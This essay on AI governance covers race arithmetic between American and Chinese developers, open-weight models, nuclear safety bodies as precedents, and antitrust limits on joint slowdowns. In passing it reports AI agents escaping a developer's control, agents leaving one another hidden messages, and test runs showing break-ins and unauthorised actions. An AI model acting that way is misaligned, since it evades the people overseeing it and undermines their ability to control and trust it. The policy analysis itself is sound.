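Amodei thinks developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. If they slowed down more, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones controlled by AI.

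Suppose American developers are six months ahead and decide on a twelve-month slowdown. For simplicity, assume they take it all at once and make no progress for a year. The table measures ability in months of progress at normal speed.

| Months since the slowdown began | American developers | Chinese developers at full speed | Chinese developers at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
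| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

If American developers lead Chinese developers by six months and pause for a year, Chinese developers working at full speed catch up after six months and are six months ahead by the end of the year. The Americans have given up a year of progress, but the most capable AI is only six months behind where it would have been without the pause, and it now belongs to developers that did not slow down. Spreading the same delay over a longer period gives the same result.

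If Chinese developers can work only at half speed, they don't catch up until the year is over, and the slowdown delays the most capable AI by the full twelve months. In general, the leaders can stop for a time equal to their lead divided by their followers' speed before being caught. This explains why an essay about slowing down also asks for tighter limits on China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wants Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. The November rule does part of this. If Moonshot's forecast is right, and if doubling the time between releases means halving the speed of progress, the half-speed column shows roughly what would happen to Moonshot.

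Anthropic's complaint about distillation slightly weakens the argument, because followers that learn by copying have less to copy when the leader stops. American developers can therefore safely wait longer if Chinese developers depend more on their models. For example, if a quarter of Chinese progress came from distillation and that share disappeared during the slowdown, catching up would take eight months instead of six.

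China's government saw the chip limits as the essay's real purpose. Stan reports that its commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, complained that Amodei was trying to widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's co-operation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. These critics are right that Amodei's aims conflict, since he wants China's help in preventing accidents that could harm everyone but also wants to slow its progress so that it can't take advantage of American caution.

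Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to win an agreement that slows both countries. The threat would work only if China believed that the United States would lift the limits in return for an agreement. A government that also valued the limits as a way to stay ahead would struggle to make that promise convincing.

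Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of. China could be ahead in robots while America has the better model for mathematics. A slightly better model isn't enough to build drones, which also need factories, minerals and engineers. This is a good reason not to treat every month of the lead as a matter of survival, but it is less persuasive if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape control while assuming that China's AI would stay obedient. The passage he quotes doesn't quite assume that, since it mentions the danger before discussing the case in which China avoids it.

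A bigger American lead might even be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before the companies succeeded. Others doubt that China is racing in the way Amodei fears. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is that China would carry on and win if America slowed down.

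In December 2026, Amodei said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He had expressed a similar view in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, calling the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

David Sacks makes a more basic objection, that the leading developers don't need anybody's help to slow down. In his reply to Amodei and Altman, he told them that their companies were the frontier, so they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected any change to antitrust law and any system of government approval because he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

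The leaders could slow the frontier by themselves, as Sacks says, but only until the nearest outsider caught up, and that outsider may well be American. If a company two months behind refused to join, a year's restraint by the others would delay the most capable AI by two months. Liability is also hard to enforce against some outsiders. An American court can make OpenAI pay for a disaster, but it would struggle to collect anything from a Chinese company with no property in the United States.

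### Models that nobody can recall

If Anthropic finds a dangerous fault in Claude, it can switch the model off for every customer. Moonshot can't do that with its open-weight model Kimi K2.5, because other people already have copies. A safety body could inspect an open-weight model before release if the developer was a member. After release, anyone with a copy and enough computing power could train the safeguards out of it.

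Open-weight models also make it easier to profit from other companies' restraint. Sacks gives two American examples in ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Thinking Machines, founded by Mira Murati, and Cursor, which makes programming tools, both trained Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. If the leading American developers delayed a model for safety tests, companies like these could offer customers something nearly as good without training a frontier model from scratch.

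The effect of an accident with such a model on other developers is much less clear. If a criminal used an altered copy of a Chinese model to shut down a hospital, people might blame the original developer, whoever altered the model, open-weight models in general, or AI as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI would suffer if people blamed AI as a whole, but they could gain if people blamed open-weight models, since a government might then restrict their cheapest competitors. Sacks already suspects Anthropic of wanting such restrictions. He says that treating Chinese models as stolen property would devastate American companies that build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

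His examples also suggest how a government could regulate the use of open-weight models. He stresses that American companies can run them on their own computers without sending data to China. Because these companies are subject to American law, Congress could require them to test altered models and watch for misuse, even if the original model was foreign. The most capable models need expensive hardware, which limits how many people can run them privately. But the hardware is getting cheaper, and a criminal group that could afford it would not register with anyone.

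Liability law also leaves a gap. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules make software suppliers strictly liable for harm caused by defects, but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that gave its model away might argue that it owed nothing to anyone the model harmed, while a company that built a paid product on the model would probably be liable.

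### American companies outside the group

Which American developers count as outsiders depends on the body. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, but it isn't one of SAFA's planned founders.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was not among the Forum's founders or the two companies that joined the following year. It has since become SpaceXAI, part of Musk's rocket company. Like Meta, it signed the accord but isn't among SAFA's founders. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Axios as saying that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for the industry to slow down. An hour after Amodei published his essay in September, Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but he didn't commit his company to anything.

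SpaceXAI could take more advantage of its competitors' restraint than any Chinese developer could. SpaceX owns the data centre that Epoch AI used as the world's largest in its comparison with China. The company needs no licence for its chips, and American businesses can buy from it without worrying about where their data goes.

American developers outside the shared body are also much easier to bring in. An act of Congress could bind Meta and SpaceXAI along with everyone else, and members of a voluntary body could ask their large customers to buy only from audited developers.

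### How nuclear operators dealt with foreign plants

INPO had no authority outside the United States, but its members were still exposed to foreign accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The accident ended the nuclear power industry in Italy, which had no reactors of that design and did not share a regulator with the Soviet Union. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

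In 1975 an accident at a Chernobyl-type reactor near Leningrad had already revealed some of the same weaknesses, but the Soviet authorities kept it quiet, and the staff at Chernobyl learned little from it. This was much like the failure to pass on the lessons of Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, except that Soviet secrecy was official policy.

In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Almost every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant is a member, including those in China and Russia. Members exchange reports of accidents and near misses and review one another's plants.

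A review is much like one of INPO's. Engineers from other operators spend two or three weeks at a plant, watch people work, talk to them, and compare what they see with standards the members have agreed on. They report what needs improving to the plant's operator. Since the Fukushima accident, members have been supposed to receive a review at least every four years.

WANO can't close a plant or fine its owner. It keeps its reviews confidential, so neighbours and foreign governments can't use them to put pressure on a bad operator. It also lacks a single regulator to back it up the way the NRC backed INPO at Peach Bottom. Its reviews find only the problems that reviewers look for. Fukushima's owner was a member of WANO in 2011, but reviews then focused on daily operation and much less on whether a plant could survive an extreme tsunami. WANO later extended them to cover emergency planning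 and aspects of plant design.

These weaknesses probably made it easier for governments to accept WANO. The members are operators, so no state had to sign a treaty or submit to foreign inspectors with legal powers. Confidentiality protected everyone from embarrassment. The visits went both ways, so Soviet and Western engineers could learn from each other's plants. Watching a crew run a civilian power station also reveals little about nuclear weapons. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government had a further reason to agree, because it needed to persuade its people and neighbours that its other reactors were safe.

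The arrangement has survived serious conflict between its members' governments. Jeff Place told Gallier that several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, but stayed in the association. WANO's Atlanta centre, which works alongside INPO, covers some plants in China, and its staff visit an unusual reactor at Shidao Bay several times a year. WANO is also setting up a centre in Shanghai. Place said INPO lends people to these foreign programmes largely to "de-risk any poor performance around the globe" that could affect other plants.

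INPO can share its knowledge freely because a better-run Chinese reactor takes no business from an American utility. An American AI developer that taught DeepSeek how to contain its agents would be helping a competitor. Some of that help would be harmless, such as a warning that agents had learned to leave one another messages. But methods that make a model more reliable also make it easier to sell, and perhaps more useful to an army. Governments are also less likely to treat AI companies as ordinary businesses. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher whom Stan quotes, argues that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Few governments would let foreign engineers spend three weeks inside such a company.

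### Signs of shared concern in China and Europe

China's leaders have begun to describe the danger in terms similar to Amodei's. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that AI able to improve itself ever faster could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language the strongest on this risk to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

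Officials can learn from an essay in Qiushi which concerns are respectable, but the essay doesn't slow any developer down. The announcement by China's economic planning agency on 3 November may matter more. The agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Chinese developers could not leave national rules the way an American company can leave the Frontier Model Forum. If the standards covered developers' internal tests as well as products on sale, they would deal with accidents like the one at OpenAI. China could also adopt them without trusting the United States, because a model that escaped its developer's control in Hangzhou would endanger China first.

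People at Chinese developers feel pressure to race, too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. He wrote that if he slowed his company's work, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* described their own position in much the same way. But Liu concludes that everyone should have the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to control it. Someone who thinks this will see a slowdown led by those companies as a way to keep him out, and publishing a model's weights as the remedy.

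The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France promoted, is the nearest thing AI has to an international agreement that includes both states and developers. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

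The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. WANO's formal rules were also weak, but its members included nearly all the world's nuclear operators, among them the owner of Chernobyl. An agreement to share alerts is most useful when the company that has the accident is a member. Under the Paris Call, OpenAI has promised to alert others if its agents escape again, but Google and Meta have made no such promise.

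## What antitrust law lets competing developers agree

A shared safety body would need competing developers to make agreements with one another, which American antitrust law restricts. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that worries about antitrust keep them from working together on security. How far they are right depends on the kind of agreement, because the law leaves developers plenty of room to warn one another of danger but very little to agree to slow down.

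### How courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts don't apply those words literally. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", such as competitors fixing prices or dividing up customers. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

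Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Courts normally treat an agreement to produce less like price-fixing, because customers get less for their money. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could see a joint pause in AI development this way. He cites a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. The Court made an exception for football because college sport can't exist unless teams agree on some rules, but it still struck the limits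 down under the rule of reason. AI developers would struggle to claim that exception, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it, even if competitors then do the same for their own reasons. OpenAI therefore needed no permission for its pauses in 2026. Companies may also jointly ask the government for new rules. The Supreme Court has protected such requests since 1961, which helps the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* because their petition asked for government support.

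### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing their fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society said that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, so a court could not hear evidence that one industry would be better off without it.

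Developers could defend a safety agreement in two ways that sound alike. They could say that a common test helps customers compare models and makes them more willing to buy. A court can weigh that defence because it claims that the agreement improves competition. Or they could say that competition pushes everyone to release models too early. That is Amodei's main reason for wanting a slowdown, and it is very close to the argument the engineers made when they lost their case.

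In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test, a rule requiring both to test would have left both better off. An economist would consider that a good reason for an agreement, but a court following the engineers' case might treat it as two competitors agreeing not to compete on speed.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But the engineers also said they were protecting the public from dangerous buildings and bridges, so the two cases differ mainly in scale. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned against letting judges balance safety against competition at all, because companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too.

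### Warnings, common tests and slowdowns

If OpenAI had understood in May 2026 that its agents were leaving one another messages and had warned Anthropic, a court would almost certainly have applied the rule of reason, because the warning would not have limited what either company sold. A plaintiff would have had trouble showing any harm to competition. The antitrust risk rises if engineers also discuss prices, customers or release dates. A company can avoid most of that risk by sharing the technical facts and leaving out its plans.

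Agreeing to use the same test before release carries more antitrust risk. Developers still compete if each decides for itself what to do about the result. But if they promise each other not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell, though they could argue that customers benefit from knowing that every model on the market has passed.

A company can also misuse a safety test to harm a competitor. A small company, Hydrolevel, had invented a new safety device for boilers. An executive at its main competitor was also an officer of the engineering committee that interpreted the national boiler code. He helped arrange a letter from the committee implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which ran the committee, liable under antitrust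 law.

SAFA, the planned standards body, would face the same danger. For instance, if it required every developer to be able to switch off its models, no open-weight model could pass. The rule might be sensible, but it would remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. Independent directors, open membership and a right of appeal would make such a rule easier to defend.

Just Security gives an example that falls between agreeing on a test and agreeing to slow down. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new frontier model before its release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their competitors did too. Such an agreement would delay all their products by another two months, and a court might see that as a limit on output.

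Joint slowdowns carry the most antitrust risk, though how much depends on their design. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger. The table gives Felstead's view of different versions, and of a pause required by Congress.

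| How the pause works | Do developers agree with each other? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | No | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Arguably | Easier to defend, but one firm's failure still holds back another's products |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Yes | High, because a court might condemn it outright |
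| A statute requires developers to stop | No | Largely disappears |

Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are the ones that prove an agreement exists. In the earlier five-year example, it was reasonable for a developer to keep its promise to test because inspectors caught a cheat within a month. Those inspectors' contracts would be among the first documents a plaintiff's lawyer asked for. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court, but developers couldn't rely on it.

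OpenAI has already made a promise that might cause antitrust trouble. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But as Felstead (2026) noted in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

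### Two cases about cars, and European law

Regulators have good reason to distrust competitors who say they are slowing down together in the public interest. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers and their trade association of agreeing since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had described the arrangement as co-operation to reduce smog. They settled the case that year without admitting wrongdoing.

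The European Union's main rule against such agreements, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly covers those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission used this article to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies and Daimler had discussed the size of the tanks that hold AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

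AI developers would say that, unlike the car makers, who held back a technology that protected people, they were holding back a dangerous one. But slower AI would also delay useful products, and a court would find it hard to tell those delays from delays to dangerous technology.

European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and real competition remains. Felstead quotes European guidance that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Joint research into containing AI agents could fit that description, but a joint slowdown fits it poorly. An exemption from the US Congress would not bind the European Commission.

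### Why utilities had less difficulty

The Atomic Energy Act expressly kept antitrust law in force for companies that owned reactors, including the utilities that founded INPO. But a plaintiff would have had little to challenge, because the utilities rarely competed for customers. Customers in Georgia, for example, could not choose to buy power from a utility in Ohio, so an inspection of an Ohio reactor could not reduce their choices.

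INPO also helped reactors run more of the time, so customers got more electricity. When a reactor had to stop for safety's sake, as at Peach Bottom, the NRC ordered it to. AI developers that agreed on a slowdown would be doing for themselves what the NRC did for the utilities. (Nuclear operators that now sell power in competitive markets would have a similar problem if they used INPO's meetings to agree when to take reactors offline, since this would raise the price of power.)

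Informal encouragement from the government would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high argued that federal officials had known about it, but the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. The White House's advice to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards would therefore be a poor defence if those standards delayed products. The September accord is much safer, because its main commitments concern each company's control of its own models. A compulsory organisation under a federal agency, such as Thomas proposes, would be safer still if Congress made clear that the organisation's rules took precedence over antitrust law.

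### Guidance and research ventures

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law, issued guidelines for companies on collaborating with competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement. One reason they gave was that the guidelines did not address fast-changing technologies such as AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied that the agencies had written them after studying how antitrust should deal with rapid technological change. On that view, the agencies would do better to revise the guidelines for AI than to have none.

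The withdrawal of the guidelines took away some reassurance for company lawyers, but hardly any protection for the leading developers. The guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly hold more than that between them. The safety zone also never covered agreements that courts condemn outright.

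Early in 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to write new guidelines. Several groups, including the institute, asked them to cover AI security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for clearer treatment of four kinds of collaboration, including safety testing and common standards. The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines since. In mid-November, most of the Chamber's experts still said that guidance would be useful.

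A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. ProMarket suggested this as a way to keep AI companies that work together on security from becoming a cartel. Just Security objects that a review often takes months, which is too slow when engineers have found a dangerous flaw. But the department could move faster. In the spring of 2020 it promised to answer requests connected with the Covid-19 pandemic within a week, and it soon cleared a plan by competing distributors to get medical supplies to hospitals. Developers could also get a plan for sharing warnings cleared in advance, so that they would not need a review for each warning.

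The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers stronger protection to joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture pay only for the harm they caused if they lose, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act could cover developers' joint experiments on detecting deceptive models. It expressly excludes agreements to limit output, so it would not protect a joint slowdown. Just Security adds that researchers who need to exchange a quick message will seldom have set up a formal venture first.

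In 2004 Congress extended the Act to bodies that set standards through open and balanced procedures. SAFA might qualify, but the extension protects only the standards body, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face antitrust liability for what they did through SAFA.

### Proposals for clearer protection

Felstead wants Congress or the agencies to protect safety work explicitly, but he opposes any general exemption for AI companies. Congress could amend the research Act to let developers agree to limit output for a limited time, subject to review, if they can link the limits to a specific danger. He also suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law. In 2014 the agencies had found a similar problem in cybersecurity, where companies were reluctant to warn each other of attacks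 because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies said publicly that antitrust law should not prevent such warnings, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 law.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill along these lines on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties in the House. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect developers that share information or help one another to deal with six kinds of danger, including biological weapons, theft by China, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It would also protect companies that jointly delay a model, if they notify the Justice Department first. People at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, support the bill in a Just Security article.

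The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing one of the listed dangers. That would be easy for a warning about a dangerous flaw but much harder for a delay, which also saves the companies money and may protect the leader's position. A plaintiff would only need to find one email in which an executive welcomed those advantages. These safeguards make the bill hard to abuse, but they may leave cautious lawyers almost as worried about a slowdown as they are now.

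Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay about slowing down, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made the agreement mostly in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably to the essay. The plaintiffs say it began with the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July.

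The plaintiffs argue that subscribers will get less for their money if competitors agree to improve their models more slowly. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the case as a defence of safety. He says AI could kill everyone if private deals between the most powerful technology companies control how safe it is.

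The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Courts regularly dismiss complaints that show only that competitors said or did similar things, and Musk's "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement. The petition was a request to the government. The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show that any company has slowed down, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models in November.

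The companies' private talks about SAFA may be more useful to the plaintiffs than anything Amodei published. If the court rejects the first attempts to dismiss the case, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand records of what the companies told one another. By early December there was no news of a ruling.

Public proposals to slow down carry another risk, because the FTC has used its own powers against unfair competition to pursue companies that publicly invited a competitor to collude, even when nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to tell his only major competitor how they could end a price war. Felstead quotes a June essay in which Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic's purpose was very different,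 but its statement was also a public signal to competitors about how they could all compete less intensely.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated this difficulty in his essay, writing that the government could help by arranging safety discussions between developers, or at least by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. Each may have been right about a different part of the plan, because a developer can let outside evaluators in without agreeing anything with its competitors, but can't lawfully negotiate a limit on the pace of development with them.

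The industry then seems to have asked for something broader than Amodei's waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a co-ordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the exemption would protect established companies from competitors.

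FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had made the same complaint on 15 September, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. Ferguson doesn't oppose all guidance, and as a commissioner in 2024 he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

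Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Trump, too, rejected the calls for regulation at first. But officials seem more willing to let developers co-operate to defend their lead against Chinese developers than to let them slow down together. In April 2026 the administration promised to help American companies co-ordinate against distillation. That month Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still stop unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

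Some supporters of strong antitrust enforcement reject the request altogether. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and offer their own way of structuring safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, gives a fuller argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She says companies can share safety information without colluding. She thinks the fear of lawsuits makes companies careful, partly because investors won't fund a product that could bring enormous claims. She also thinks a cartel could protect its members from this pressure.

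Teachout's argument about information is well supported. Her point about liability also fits Trout's worry that a mutual insurer might keep everyone's standards low. She is less convincing about the worst disasters, where the damage could far exceed a developer's assets. And investors have put enormous sums into Anthropic even though it warns them of a catastrophe in its prospectus.

Others think the companies mostly don't need what they are asking for. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room than the debate suggests, through several routes that differ in protection and oversight. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed a formal exemption. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety within current law. Another noted that industries have long presented standards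 that kept out competitors as safety measures. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit co-ordination.

Miller and these experts are persuasive about warnings and tests, but they offer less help to a developer that wants a binding agreement to slow down. A business review letter can't make a limit on output lawful, and the expert who cited the engineers' case thought that case might prevent courts from weighing safety at all.

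### Whether the law or the fear of it is the larger obstacle

The best evidence that fear of antitrust law limits co-operation between developers is their caution over distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Rivalry between them is an unlikely reason for holding back, because distillation helps Chinese companies undercut all of them, which gives them every commercial reason to co-operate. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing some information about distillation but weren't sure how much they could lawfully share. The Forum's members would benefit from legal protection, so Meserole had some reason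 to stress the problem.

Another common example is the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. Felstead suggests that they may have feared regulators. This is weaker evidence that antitrust law limits cooperation, because neither company would want a competitor to study an unreleased model even if the law allowed it.

A small legal risk can stop a useful agreement. In the four-firm example, a body that halved the chance of an accident at every member saved each of them 1.6 a year. If joining it also brought a 5 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit costing 40, the expected legal cost would be 2.0 a year, and a selfish firm would stay out. Most of the 40 could come from years of litigation, even if the firm eventually won. This calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to people outside the four firms.

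Damages could be large if the companies lost. Suppose 20 million Americans pay $20 a month for AI, and a court decides that a slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The harm would be $240 million a year, which the court would triple to $720 million. Companies of this size could pay that. But if business customers also sued, and had lost the same 5 per cent on purchases of $100 billion a year, their tripled damages would be $15 billion. A plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy, and that company has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others pay their share. Developers that slowed down together would therefore be liable for each other's conduct, although they aren't liable for each other's accidents.

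Developers' fear of antitrust law is a larger obstacle to warnings and most shared tests than the law itself, and clear guidance from the agencies would remove much of that fear. A joint slowdown is different because the law itself is the obstacle, and developers that want a binding one need an act of Congress. Guidance would not be enough, since customers and state governments can sue even when federal officials approve. In April 2026, for example, a group of states won a jury verdict against the concert company Live Nation after the Justice Department had settled its own case.

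Antitrust law does much less to explain why developers have nothing like INPO's inspections. It does not stop a developer from admitting outside evaluators, publishing reports of its own accidents or hiring a demanding auditor. A shared inspectorate would carry some antitrust risk if one company's engineers examined another's unreleased models, because they would learn what it planned to sell and when. Developers could reduce that risk by having the inspectorate employ its own staff and keep prices and release dates out of its reports.

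## Whether developers can judge one another's safety practices

Antitrust law allows AI developers to admit outside inspectors, but inspectors also need a standard and a way to check whether a company meets it. The nuclear industry had much of this in 1979 and built the rest. AI developers mostly write their own standards, and inspectors would need to see much of the information that developers least want competitors to have.

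### How inspectors compare nuclear plants

American nuclear plants differ more than people who recommend INPO as a model sometimes imply. Four manufacturers supplied nearly all the reactors running in 1979. About two-thirds of today's reactors are pressurised-water reactors, which use hot water from the core to boil water in a second circuit. The rest boil water in the core. The largest reactors produce more than twice the power of the smallest. Utilities also hired different engineering firms to design the rest of each plant, so two reactors from the same manufacturer could have different control rooms and back-up systems. France, by contrast, built most of its reactors in a few standard series for a single operator.

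This variety limited what one plant could learn from another. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at Davis-Besse and the damaged one at Three Mile Island, but only seven of the other American reactors then running. A warning about the stuck valve would have mattered most to those nine, but operators at any plant could have learned from it not to rely on a single instrument.

Inspectors can compare plants with different equipment by looking at how crews behave and what results they get. The NRC licenses both reactors and the people who operate them, and each plant's licence includes detailed limits, such as how long it may run with a safety pump out of service. Operators must report certain events to the NRC, usually within 60 days, and INPO passes on the lessons. Plants also have performance measures in common. One is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation,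 or about ten months, where a lower number indicates better performance whoever built the reactor.

AI developers have no such measure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about 4 of every 100,000 of its test runs, while the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Nobody can tell from these figures whose models or precautions were safer, because the tests were different, the institute had deliberately given one model internet access, and the two organisations may not have counted the same things.

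### What twelve safety policies have in common

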